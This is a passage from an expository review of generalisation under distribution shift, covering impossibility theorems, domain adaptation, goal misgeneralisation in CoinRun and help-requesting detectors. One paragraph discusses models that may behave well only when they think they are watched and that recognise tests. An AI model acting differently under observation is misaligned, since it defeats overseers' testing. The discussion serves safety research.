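Kang and colleagues ran experiments on eight image and text datasets with three loss functions. They measured the shift by training a small model to distinguish the new inputs from the training inputs. The easier this was, the closer the predictions generally came to c*, with exceptions including adversarial images. This seems to happen because each layer responds strongly only to certain patterns, which are less present in unfamiliar inputs. The signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's fixed bias terms, which approximate c*, dominate the output. A theorem for a simplified network shows that the signal collapses if an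 input lacks the right patterns, but it does not show that unfamiliar inputs must lack them.

Later results partly support this account. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) also found that unfamiliar images have smaller internal representations. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves that if distance makes certain models for tabular data weight all their training examples almost equally, they give the same prediction for every sufficiently distant input. Their accuracy on those inputs is therefore how often that one label is correct.

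Other networks can make extremely large predictions far from their training data instead of drifting to a constant. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proves this for infinitely wide networks of a standard type, and shows that one normalisation layer prevents it. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) concludes that both behaviours occur, depending on the architecture and the input. It argues that drifting to a constant is in some ways more dangerous, because a plausible middling answer arouses less suspicion than an absurd one.

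Kang and colleagues used the drift to make a classifier cautious. They gave it a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer, and trained it to predict the reward of each option. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any given class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. This is less than the 0 for declining, so a network whose predictions drift to the average declines. In experiments on four datasets, it declined more often as the shift grew, while an ordinary classifier almost never did.

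*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found a related effect in language models, whose answers to unfamiliar questions drifted towards those they had learned to give for unfamiliar examples during fine-tuning. Developers can therefore teach a model to decline unfamiliar questions by fine-tuning it with refusals as the answers to those examples.

The default is cautious only if the cautious action has the highest average reward over the training data. With the rewards that Kang and colleagues used, naming a class that makes up more than 80% of the data has a positive average reward, so the drift would lead the network to name that class. The same problem affects the agent at the junctions. Suppose it can also wait safely, which is worth 6. If half of its training junctions were grey and half blue, each turn was worth 4.5 on average, so an agent that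 drifts to the averages waits. If 80% were grey, turning right was worth 7.2 on average, so the agent turns right at the red junction. If its encoder places red close to grey, the agent may not drift at all, and it then turns right with a forecast of 9.

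## Why no method can guarantee performance under unrestricted shift

With every method so far, the agent's choice at the red junction depends on whether it treats red like grey or like blue. Neither a better encoder nor any other learning method can determine which is correct, because the training data contain no evidence either way. The proof is short.

### The argument from two environments

Suppose that four premises hold:

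1. Two environments produce the same training data with the same probabilities.
2. The learner's behaviour on a new input depends only on its design, its training data, the input itself and perhaps some random numbers.
3. On some new input, the right action in one environment is the wrong action in the other.
4. The guarantee has to cover both environments.

By premises 1 and 2, the learner chooses each action with the same probability in both environments. By premise 3, it cannot be reliably right in both, and premise 4 rules out ignoring either environment.

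The red junction is a repainted grey junction with the bay on the right in one environment, and a repainted blue junction with the bay on the left in the other. Training included only grey, worn grey and blue junctions, which are identical in the two environments. An agent that turns right at the red junction with probability p loses 9(1 − p) in the first environment and 9p in the second.

| Rule at the red junction | Loss if repainted grey | Loss if repainted blue | Worst case |
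|---|---|---|---|
| Always turn right | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Always turn left | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Turn right with probability 0.8 | 1.8 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Toss a fair coin | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The two losses always add up to 9, so the larger one is at least 4.5. No rule has a smaller worst-case loss than flipping the coin, which still loses half of the available reward.

The worst-case loss is larger with more exits. If the junction had ten exits and only one led to the bay, the agent would choose at least one exit with a probability of at most 0.1. In the environment where that exit leads to the bay, the agent would lose at least 8.1.

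Any guarantee for the red junction therefore requires dropping one of the premises. Restricting the shift can exclude one of the environments (premise 4). Asking someone where the exits lead gives the agent information from outside its training data (premise 2), and a safe place to wait gives it an action acceptable in both environments (premise 3).

### More data of the same kind

Training for longer does not help if the extra data come from the same distribution. Suppose we start by giving the two environments equal odds. Any sequence of grey and blue junctions is equally probable in both, so by Bayes' rule the odds are still equal after the agent has seen a thousand of these junctions or a billion.

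Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, prove a general impossibility result for classifiers with two labels. The result covers any collection of at least three labelling rules on an infinite list of inputs, and any test distribution that gives every input nonzero probability. In each case, there is a training distribution with infinitely many different inputs and an error rate ε above zero such that, whatever the learner and the sample size, some rule in the collection leads to a test error above ε at least half of the time.

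When there are only two possible labels, at least two of any three rules must give the same label at each input. Some pair of rules therefore agrees on infinitely many inputs. If training uses only those inputs, the learner receives the same data whichever of the two rules is correct. Wherever the two rules differ, the learner's answer is wrong under one of them. If such inputs make up 10% of the test distribution, the learner's error rate is at least 5% under one of the two rules.

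This obstacle disappears if the collection of rules is finite and training can produce every input. Yang and colleagues prove that a finite sample is then enough, but it may have to be very large. If one training episode in 10,000 includes a red junction, the agent needs about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

### When the first mistake is final

An agent could instead learn at the red junction itself, by taking a turn and seeing where it leads. But the pit is permanent, so an agent that turns the wrong way loses the full value of 9 and never gets to use what it has learned. Learning this way would work well if the agent could leave the pit. After a wrong turn, it could spend one step in the pit, return to the junction and then turn the right way. It would reach the bay at the third step instead of the first, which is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. The mistake would reduce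 the value by only 1.71, and the agent would know the way on every later visit.

The junction example is based on the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The agent cannot find out which action leads to high reward without taking one, and by then it may be too late to get that reward. Therefore, no algorithm can guarantee high reward without a further assumption.

Plaut points out that most learning algorithms with guarantees essentially try every possible behaviour, which is reasonable only if the agent can recover from any error. Even researchers in safe reinforcement learning typically assume a limit on the harm from a single step. These assumptions fail for a robotic surgeon. Plaut calls the errors that matter "irreparable" rather than irreversible, because we can make up for some errors that we cannot undo, for example by replacing a broken mug.

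### Which assumptions are enough for a classifier

In domain adaptation, the learner also receives unlabelled test inputs, which might seem to supply the missing information. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, the 2010 paper by Ben-David and colleagues, shows that they often do not. It considers three assumptions, two of which concern terms in the domain-adaptation bound:

- **Small d:** the training and test inputs are similar, as far as the classifiers in H can distinguish them.
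- **Small λ:** some classifier in H has a low error in both domains.
- **Covariate shift:** each input has the same correct label in both domains.

The bound shows that the first two conditions together are enough. If only one of them holds alongside covariate shift, no algorithm can guarantee performance, however many examples it has.

Covariate shift and a small d may not be enough to guarantee good test performance. In one example, 2,000 points are numbered in order along a line, with the odd-numbered points used for training and the even-numbered ones for testing. H contains threshold classifiers, which label every point below a cut-off 1 and the rest 0. Two thresholds disagree only on the points between their cut-offs, where the numbers of odd and even points differ by at most one, so d is at most 0.001.

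Now suppose every training label is 0, and the test labels are either all 0 or all 1. Covariate shift holds in both cases, because no point occurs in both domains. The learner receives the same data in both cases. If its classifier has a test error of 20% in one case, its error is 80% in the other, so no learner can guarantee an error below 50%.

Assuming covariate shift and a small λ can fail in a similar way. In one example, the training inputs are spread between 0 and 1, and the test inputs all lie above 0.99, at points that never appear in training. The training label is 1 below 0.97, 0 between 0.97 and 0.99, and 1 above 0.99. The test labels are again either all 1 or all 0. In each case, some threshold has a combined error of at most 2% over the two domains, but the threshold differs between the cases, and the learner cannot tell which case it is in.

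The same example shows a risk of importance weighting. Plain training puts the cut-off at 0.97, where it makes the fewest mistakes, and so predicts 0 for every test input. Importance weighting gives more weight to the training inputs above 0.99, where the test inputs lie, and predicts 1 instead.

| Correct test labels | Test error of plain training | Test error with importance weighting |
|---|---|---|
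| All 1 | Near 100% | Near 0% |
| All 0 | Near 0% | Near 100% |

The two domains share no inputs in these examples, but Ben-David and colleagues note that the conclusion would still hold if the training distribution gave the missing points a very small probability.

### How many examples the learner needs

If d and λ are both small, ordinary training on labelled data is enough, and the sample size depends on the VC dimension of H in the usual way. Learning under other assumptions that look just as strong can require far more data.

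Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, study covariate shift under very favourable conditions. No input is more than twice as common in the test domain as in training, and the learner knows a class with a VC dimension of 1 that contains a perfect classifier for the test domain. Even so, for some such classes, no algorithm can keep the test error below ε with probability 1 − δ unless the labelled and unlabelled examples together number at least

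√[(1 − 2(ε + δ)) |X|],

where |X| is the number of possible inputs. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels. With ε = δ = 0.1, a problem of this size could require about 2.6 × 10³⁸ examples. Ben-David and Urner show that, in some settings, most of the examples can be unlabelled, but nobody could collect that many unlabelled images either.

If the known class instead contains a perfect classifier for the training domain, the learner needs only a constant factor more data than it would without a shift, as Ben-David (2012) explains in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*. The learner can make its training error arbitrarily small, and the limit on how much more common any input becomes keeps the test error small too.

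Ben-David also describes a guarantee for the simplest version of "encode, compare, act", in which a classifier copies the label of the nearest training input. The inputs are points in an n-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and the correct label of each input stays the same. With m labelled examples, the expected test error is at most

2 × (lowest achievable error) + φ(L) + (4L√n / C) m^(−1/(n+1)).

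When each input has a single correct label, φ(L) is the share of inputs that have a differently labelled input within distance 1/L. C is the smallest ratio of a region's probability in training to its probability in the test domain.

This guarantee requires training data that adequately cover every region that matters in use, and boundaries between labels that run through sparsely populated areas. Even then, the last term shrinks very slowly in high dimensions as examples are added. With L = 10 and C = 0.5, reducing it to 0.1 takes about 1.4 billion examples in two dimensions and about 3 × 10³⁷ in ten.

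### How no-free-lunch theorems differ

These results resemble the "no-free-lunch" theorems of learning theory and optimisation, though there are important differences. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, compares its theorem on out-of-distribution generalisation to one that Wolpert and Macready published in 1997.

One type of no-free-lunch theorem averages over every possible labelling rule. Suppose a learner has not seen four of the inputs, each labelled 0 or 1. There are 16 ways to label them, and any set of predictions gets two of the four right on average, so no algorithm beats guessing. This result is easy to dismiss because almost all labellings of a large set of inputs look like random noise, and hardly anyone thinks the world is like that. The two-environment argument avoids this objection because it needs only two environments,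 and both can be simple and plausible, such as a junction before and after repainting.

A learner can fail because it has too few examples and too many possible rules. If training and test inputs come from the same distribution, a smaller class of rules or a larger sample can solve this problem. Yang and colleagues prove that neither is enough when the split between training and test inputs is arbitrary. For any class of at least three rules on an infinite set of inputs, and any number M, we can choose M training inputs whose labels are not enough for any learner to identify every rule in the class.

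(With only two rules, a guarantee is possible if they agree on finitely many inputs, because a large enough training set must then contain an input on which they differ.)

Yang and colleagues conclude that a guarantee always depends on both the class of rules and how the inputs the learner sees are related to those it does not see.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves that no method can learn even to recognise unfamiliar inputs for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. This holds even if the two distributions never overlap. Any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many such pairs, which the learner cannot tell apart.

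### The objection that the world has structure

Arguably, a guarantee need not cover every environment we can describe, because the world is not arbitrary. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) develop this idea in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Suppose a classifier learns to distinguish cats from dogs on images whose top-left pixel is always red. It could have learned the intended rule, or one that gives the opposite answer whenever that pixel is not red. Both fit the training data perfectly. The standard theorems do not rule out the second rule, although hardly anyone expects a real classifier to start confusing cats with dogs because one pixel has turned yellow.

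Aaronson and colleagues compare this to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An object is "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every green emerald seen so far is equally good evidence that emeralds are green and that they are grue. Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" for being less simple than "green", because people who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would find "green" the complicated word.

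Their answer is that we perceive the world through distinct features, and that we should prefer rules that depend on few of them. "Green" depends only on the kind of stone, while "grue" also depends on the date. They prove that if the correct rule uses at most k of n features, a learner that considers only such rules needs a number of examples that grows roughly in proportion to

(VC dimension of the rules on k features + k log n) / ε.

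Going from a thousand features to a million therefore only doubles the second term. With high probability, every rule that uses at most k features and fits the training data then has an error of at most ε on the training distribution. The same bound holds under any shift that preserves the joint distribution of the features that the learned rule and the correct rule use, however the other features change.

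The condition has to include the features that the learned rule uses. If the learner has learned a rule that uses the red pixel, changing that pixel can make every answer wrong, even though the correct rule ignores it.

In the junction example, this theorem would cover a new lamp beside a grey junction if both rules ignore lamps. It would not cover the red junction, because the correct turn depends on wall colour and red never occurred in training. The guarantee relies on the structure of the world, and assuming that structure restricts the shift.

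Aaronson and colleagues also used US census data to train a model to predict whether people in California earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested it on people in Texas. Accuracy here is the average of the accuracies on the two income groups.

| Average number of columns used | Accuracy on new Californians | Accuracy in Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
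| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Nothing in the Californian results indicates that the largest model will do so much worse in Texas. The experiment is good evidence that using fewer features can help under a real shift. It does not test the theorem, because nobody knows which features the correct rule uses, and the experiment compared the distributions of single features instead of their joint distribution.

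Structure can sometimes give an exact guarantee. Yang and colleagues cite a result about machines that read a string one symbol at a time and remember only which of q states they are in. If we know how such a machine classifies every string of up to 2q − 2 symbols, we know how it classifies strings of any length. For q = 10 and two symbols, 524,286 strings are enough. The guarantee depends on training that includes all these short strings. Yang and colleagues warn that a bound for longer strings does not carry over to other ways of ordering the inputs, such as by difficulty.

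The objection is therefore right that a useful guarantee does not have to cover every conceivable environment. But anyone offering one should state the structure it relies on, because users may be able to judge a specific assumption, such as whether their walls will change colour, but cannot judge one as vague as "the world is reasonable".

### The objection that broad training makes everything familiar

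Large models train on so much data that few inputs may be truly new to them. This breadth probably explains much of the general image editor's success in the previous section.

The type of data matters as well as the amount. In *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to distinguish birds from cats in upright images and images rotated by 60 degrees. Adding training images reduced the error at new angles close to these two, but at angles much further away the error stayed high and sometimes rose.

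Those networks were tiny by current standards, so the experiment is weak evidence about large models. Plaut, citing a 2025 paper by Zhang and others, reports that language models of all sizes do worse under distribution shift in many settings. Making models larger had therefore not removed the problem by then, though newer models may well lose less performance.

No training set can include every combination of circumstances. Thirty yes-or-no features have about a billion combinations, and each further feature doubles the number. A model that handles new combinations correctly relies on some structure that links them to those in its training set.

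Some cases also remain ambiguous however many examples the model has seen. Plaut describes a robot that learned to make coffee on uncluttered surfaces and then finds a vase in its way. Its training is compatible with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral. Adding vases to the training data would settle this case, but the same problem would arise with other objects.

Correct labels may not be enough either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent that trains on correct answers to questions. The agent may learn to give correct answers, or to give the answers a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, but they differ on new questions the engineer would get wrong.

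Finally, the environment can change while the input stays the same. After training, someone could swap the exits of an ordinary grey junction. The agent would recognise the walls, turn right as it had learned to, and enter the pit. Unrestricted shift includes changes like this, so even an agent that had seen every possible image would have no performance guarantee.

Testing a model before release leaves a similar gap. Plaut treats the change from supervised to unsupervised use as a distribution shift, because a model might behave well only when its input suggests that people are watching. Some language models already generate comments during tests that the situation looks like a test. If a model can distinguish tests from real use, good behaviour in tests doesn't guarantee good behaviour afterwards.

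### The objection that averages are what matter

A worst case can be very unlikely, so it may seem more sensible to judge a system by its average performance. If 99% of red junctions are repainted grey ones, always turning right earns 8.91 on average. Tossing a coin earns only 4.5 on average, so it would be foolish to prefer it just for its better worst case.

But the 99% figure cannot come from the training data, because those data are equally probable whatever the red junction turns out to be. Someone has to assume the figure or estimate it by observing some red junctions. An average-case guarantee therefore also depends on an assumption about the new environment, stated as a probability instead of a list of permitted shifts.

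Averages are also misleading when one error is irreparable. Suppose a robot passes a different red junction every day, each time with a 1% chance of falling into a pit it cannot leave. Its success rate at each junction is 99%, but its chance of still working after 100 days is about 37%. Using many robots does not necessarily spread the risk. A thousand copies of one agent at the same junction all make the same choice, so either all of them reach the bay or none do.

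An average error rate also counts every error equally, however serious. AISI contrasts a typo in a hospital discharge note with a recommendation of 100 times the correct dose. It notes that guarantees of low average regret still allow single errors, and that in some settings one error could cause large-scale harm.

Average performance is usually the right measure for a spam filter, because users can recover a lost message and the developers can correct the filter. But if a system's first serious error may leave no chance to recover or correct the system, the guarantee has to cover that error directly.

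### "No guarantee" does not mean "will fail"

The impossibility results show that every learner performs badly in at least one permitted environment. They do not show that the learner is likely to meet that environment. An agent that turns right at the red junction earns the full 9 if the junction is a repainted grey one. It may have good reasons for turning right, such as knowing that the owners often repaint grey walls, but those reasons come from outside the training data.

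Systems often do well without a guarantee. Pari and colleagues' robot controller sometimes opened doors in novel scenes, although no theorem implied that it would. Past successes can be good evidence about similar future shifts, but they don't guarantee performance under different kinds of shift. These theorems don't establish how often a trained system fails on unfamiliar inputs, which is an empirical question.

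## How learned representations go wrong on inputs outside their training data

The bounds for state abstractions and behavioural metrics are useful only if we know how accurate the encoder is. We can measure a learned encoder's accuracy only on inputs similar to its training data. On other inputs, several steps in the proofs can fail, and experiments have found trained systems failing in the corresponding ways.

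### An error that data cannot bound

The value bounds for learned encoders depend on the largest gap between the learned distance and the true one, over all pairs of states. Suppose we knew the true distances between familiar states, checked 3,000 random pairs, and found no gap above 0.1. We could then be 95% confident that at most about 0.1% of such pairs have a larger gap. But the check does not limit how large those gaps are, and it does not cover pairs from another distribution. We could estimate the average gap instead of the largest, but the resulting guarantee would at best apply to states that occur about as often as they did in the data.

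We cannot check the representation of a new state against a true distance, because computing that distance requires knowing the state's rewards and transitions. Training uses an estimated target distance instead, and most of the metric methods that Luo and colleagues tested compute part of this estimate with a learned transition model. That model takes the representation as its input, so checking the representation against the estimate can be circular.

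Suppose the encoder gives the red junction the same representation as the grey one. The transition model then predicts that a right turn leads to the bay from either junction. The turn itself gives a reward of 0 at both. The target distance is therefore |0 − 0| + 0.9 × 0 = 0, which matches the learned distance, so the training loss is zero wherever the red junction's exits lead. The agent could already be in the pit by the time the next image revealed a mistake.

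### Features that did not matter in training

In another version of the example, wall colour is irrelevant in training because every junction, grey or blue, has the bay on the right. All the junctions are then bisimilar, so an encoder that matches the bisimulation metric perfectly gives them the same representation.

If someone later swaps the exits at the blue junctions, the agent needs to know a junction's colour, but its encoder has discarded it. Discarding information lets an encoder ignore unseen backgrounds, but here it makes any policy that acts on φ(x) treat the two kinds of junction alike, so the policy loses at least 4.5 at one of them. Training a new policy on thousands of the changed junctions does not help while the encoder stays frozen. A less accurate encoder that had kept some information about colour would be easier to adapt.

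Classifiers can also discard features that matter in training. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) describes classifiers whose output stays the same when a change to the input changes the correct label. This is the reverse of the better-known adversarial example, where a tiny change to the input changes the output but not the correct label.

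To find different-looking images that a classifier can't tell apart, one experiment used a network that turns each image into a list of numbers and can also run backwards, from the numbers to the image. The classifier uses only one number per class and ignores the rest. Combining the class numbers from one image with the remaining numbers from another, then running the network backwards, produced pictures that looked like the second image. The classifier gave them exactly the same probabilities as the first image.

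This worked on ImageNet, where the network had an error rate of 29.5%, close to that of some ordinary networks. A search for similar images also succeeded against ResNet-152, a standard network that cannot run backwards.

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem largely to cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. It favours representations that contain information about the label, but once one feature predicts the label perfectly, adding others brings no further benefit. To test this, they made two versions of a set of handwritten digits, one in which the position of a single pixel revealed the digit and one in which the background texture did. They then removed the pixel or shuffled the textures. The table shows the error rates.

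| Network and loss | Pixel, in training | Pixel removed | Texture, in training | Textures shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 0.0% | 73.8% | 0.0% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 0.0% | 57.1% | 0.2% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, modified loss | 0.0% | 34.7% | 0.5% | 60.0% |

Random guessing among ten digits is wrong 90% of the time, so the ResNet did little better than chance on the shuffled textures, even though every image still contained its digit.

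The modified loss adds a second classifier, trained to predict the label from the numbers that the first one ignores. The network learns to make this impossible, which forces the label information into the numbers the first classifier uses. With the same network, the modified loss reduced the error by 22 and 14 percentage points. The paper emphasises larger gains, of up to about 38 points, but these come from a comparison with the ResNet.

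A theorem supports the modified loss, but it assumes that the shift does not make the ignored numbers more informative about the label than they were in training. (Its conclusion also requires the new images to contain as much information about the label as the old ones, and the stated conditions do not ensure this.) The assumption is reasonable for the digits, whose shapes were already informative in training. It fails for the junctions in this example, because wall colour gave no information about the exits during training. The modified loss would therefore not train the encoder to keep wall colour.

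Training against small adversarial changes can make this problem worse. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that such training left classifiers more vulnerable to changes that alter the correct label but not the output. The training teaches a classifier to give the same answer for every input within a certain distance of an image, but the correct label sometimes changes within that distance. The certificates for small changes described in an earlier section have the same weakness.

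### When a new input looks exactly like an old one

If an encoder gives two inputs the same representation, anything the system computes from that representation is also the same for both, including its confidence. Suppose the red junction has the same representation as the grey one from the training data. A detector that measures the distance from φ(x) to the nearest training representation then gives the red junction a distance of 0, which marks it as maximally familiar. Lowering the detector's threshold enough to flag the red junction would also flag grey junctions.

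*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that detectors using a trained classifier's features test whether an input has unusual features rather than whether it comes from a new distribution. The detectors make unavoidable errors when the answers to these two questions differ.

The paper adds that even if the features separate new inputs from old ones, the best way to measure distance depends on what the new inputs are like. Suppose φ records the colour and brightness of a wall. A detector should give more weight to colour if it is meant to catch repainted walls and to brightness if it is meant to catch failing lamps, so its designer can't choose the right weights without knowing which change is coming.

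A detector could avoid the encoder's collisions by using the raw image. In raw colour values, red is about 221 units from mid-grey, so a threshold of 100 would flag the red junction. But it would also react to new clouds and shadows, which the encoder had usefully learned to ignore. An encoder that ignores more kinds of change can cope with more harmless ones, but its output can also omit more harmful ones.

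Collisions in a learned representation can also break block structure, even when the raw observations satisfy it. Mahajan and Zhang warn that without block structure, the same observation can come from states with very different values, and the value guarantees may fail. A camera's images may satisfy block structure, but the policy receives φ(x) instead of the image. If φ merges images of two states that call for different actions, the policy cannot distinguish those states from φ(x).

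### The right skills and the wrong goal

Even an encoder that keeps every feature does not determine which of them the agent should pursue. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a video game from the Procgen suite. The agent starts at the left of a level and must jump over obstacles and avoid enemies to reach a coin. The coin gives the only reward, which is 10, and ends the level.

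During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agents learned with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. According to Plaut, an agent trained this way collects the coin about 95% of the time by the end of training.

Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still jumped and dodged competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills in the new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had always earned the same reward, so the reward did not favour either goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves more generally that training in an environment ambiguous between goals may result in goal misgeneralisation.

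PPO trains a policy that chooses actions and a critic that predicts their value. Over 950 images, the critic's average prediction was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but whether a coin was present made no discernible difference to it. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall, it kept running right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, although in a typical run the critic's prediction peaked just before the wall. Instead of the intended goal, the policy seems to have learned to go right and the critic to value the wall.

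In a maze experiment, an agent was trained to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in its training indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so the choice must have come from the biases of the network and the training algorithm.

An agent that ignores the coin still sometimes collects it by running into it on the way. *CoinRun* (2023) measured this with a policy that cycles randomly between moving right and jumping or dropping to the right. This policy got the coin in 55.5% of levels, and a standard trained agent did only 3.63 percentage points better. The paper's own agent, which also trained with the coin at the end, reached 71.7%.

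A small amount of the right training data helps a great deal. Langosco and colleagues found that randomising the coin's position in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But this remedy requires developers to know that the coin's position might change.

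*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) relaxes that requirement by training the agent to reduce its largest regret over many levels. Developers don't need to know in advance which levels distinguish the true goal from the false one, as long as they can train on such levels with a reliable reward. If no level available before deployment distinguishes the two goals, the method may need other assumptions.

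Another approach is to use an agent's training to predict what goal it will pursue. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in over 250 unfamiliar environments. It notes that we still know comparatively little about how a sequence of training stages shapes behaviour in new environments.

### Can the agent notice that the coin has moved?

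An agent that cannot tell which goal is right could still notice that the coin is in an odd place and ask for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this on 1,000 levels in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. The mentor was a second agent trained with randomly placed coins. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose its next action.

Five of the methods compared asked for help when the agent's action probabilities suggested uncertainty. All five improved on the agent's unaided performance, but the agent mostly asked when it reached the far wall and rarely when it met the coin. Two other methods used Deep SVDD, which learns a compact region around familiar inputs and treats inputs outside it as unusual. One applied it to the image and the other to the agent's internal representation. Neither Deep SVDD method clearly beat a rule that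 asked at random steps, and the five uncertainty methods did significantly worse than that rule.

Trinh and colleagues trained two help-requesting policies directly on levels with moved coins to see how much room for improvement remained. Such training would rarely be possible in practice. Both policies did far better than requesting help at random. The one that received images requested help 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received the agent's representation requested help 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% without one, and tended to do so near ledges, where many of the coins were. Trinh and colleagues took this as a sign that the agent's representation does not capture the coin.

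This fits the finding that coins did not affect the critic's predictions, but it is indirect evidence, since a policy can ignore information in its input. Langosco and colleagues also mapped which pixels influenced the critic, and their maps highlighted both the coin and the end wall. The network may therefore have retained some information about the coin that had little effect on its behaviour.

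Plaut summarises a follow-up study by Czempin and colleagues (2026), in which an agent that asks for help hands control to the mentor for the rest of the level. The baseline agent decides at random at the start of each level whether to ask. A detector is useful only if an agent using it earns more reward than this baseline with the same amount of help.

| Method | When the agent asks | Compared with random requests |
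|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | The probability of its most likely action is below a threshold | Better, one of the two best methods |
| Heuristic | At each step, with a fixed probability | Better, one of the two best methods |
| Ensemble | Several trained networks disagree | No better |
| SVDD, on images or representations | The input is far from familiar ones | No better |

The plotted average returns range from about 8.2 to 9.6 out of 10. Only the coin gives a reward, so even a return of 8.2 means the agent collected it in 82% of levels, presumably often by accident. The methods therefore have little room to differ.

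The Heuristic ignores the agent's input completely, but the agent is more likely to have asked for help the longer a level lasts. If it asks with a probability of 1% per step, it has an 18% chance of having asked after 20 steps and an 87% chance after 200. An agent that soon runs into the coin usually finishes the level before asking, while one stuck at the wall eventually gets help. Trinh and colleagues had used the same timing rule as their random baseline.

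Plaut points out that the Heuristic works only because reaching the wall does no harm. At the junctions, an agent using the Heuristic would probably already be in the pit when it first asked for help. Plaut suggests a harder test in which the agent dies if it reaches the wrong goal.

The ensemble may have failed because all its networks trained on levels where the coin is at the end. They may all have learned to go right, and so would agree even when the coin was moved. Plaut hypothesises that the detectors in general did poorly because a small yellow object in a new position is a subtler change than those researchers usually test. These results come from one game, and detectors do reasonably well on many image benchmarks. But a good benchmark score is weak evidence that a detector will flag the particular change that makes an agent's goal wrong.

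### When detection is possible in principle

Better detectors might solve the problem. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues examine what any detector could guarantee. Their learner receives labelled examples of familiar inputs only. In use, an unknown share α of the inputs is unfamiliar, and the learner must flag these and classify the rest. Detection is learnable if some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest that any classifier in its class H can achieve as the training data grow. The same rate of convergence must hold for every permitted pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions.

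Overlap between the two distributions can make this impossible. In the extreme case they are identical, and only the source of an input makes it "unfamiliar". The best policy is then to accept everything if α is 10% and to flag everything if α is 90%, with an error of 10% either way. The training data are the same in both cases, as in the two-environment argument, so a learner flags the same share q of inputs in both. Its error exceeds the best by 0.8q in the first case and 0.8(1 − q) in the second, which is at least 40 percentage points in one of them. Fang and colleagues prove that partial overlap is enough to prevent learning if H can perfectly handle familiar inputs alone and unfamiliar inputs alone.

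Even when in-distribution and out-of-distribution data don't overlap, detection is provably not learnable if the hypothesis class H has a finite VC dimension, can flag any given input as out-of-distribution, and places no limit on how many inputs a classifier can accept. Classes of neural networks with a fixed architecture generally meet these conditions when the number of possible inputs is infinite.

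When familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, out-of-distribution detection is learnable for fully connected networks exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. With finitely many inputs, a learner can eventually see every familiar one and flag all the others. The number of possible digital images is finite, but far too large for this to help in practice.

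Fang and colleagues also identify two more useful cases:

- **A finite list of familiar distributions.** If inputs come from a bounded region, detection is learnable exactly when H is compatible with the possible shifts. This means that for each familiar distribution, a single classifier in H is nearly optimal for familiar inputs and for every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany them.
- **Inputs that fill the space fairly evenly.** Suppose familiar and unfamiliar inputs together cover a region of finite size, with a density that is nowhere too high or too low. Detection is then learnable if H is not too complex and always contains a classifier that makes no errors. A part of the region with no familiar inputs must contain unfamiliar ones, so the learner can work out where they are without seeing any.

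Both cases restrict the unfamiliar inputs in advance. Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect one detector to work in every situation.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* also considers "non-uniform" learning, a weaker goal that lets the algorithm use as many examples as a particular case requires, rather than fixing the number in advance as "uniform" learning does. The table shows the results when the familiar and unfamiliar distributions have separate supports.

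| Further assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | Impossible | Impossible |
| A gap wider than τ between the supports | Possible | Possible if the familiar support has a bounded width |
| Familiar or unfamiliar inputs have a smooth density | Possible | Possible if the familiar support has a bounded width |
| The familiar support is convex (it has no holes or dents) | Impossible in two or more dimensions | Impossible in two or more dimensions |
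| The familiar support is convex and its distribution has a density | Possible | Impossible, even with a bounded width |

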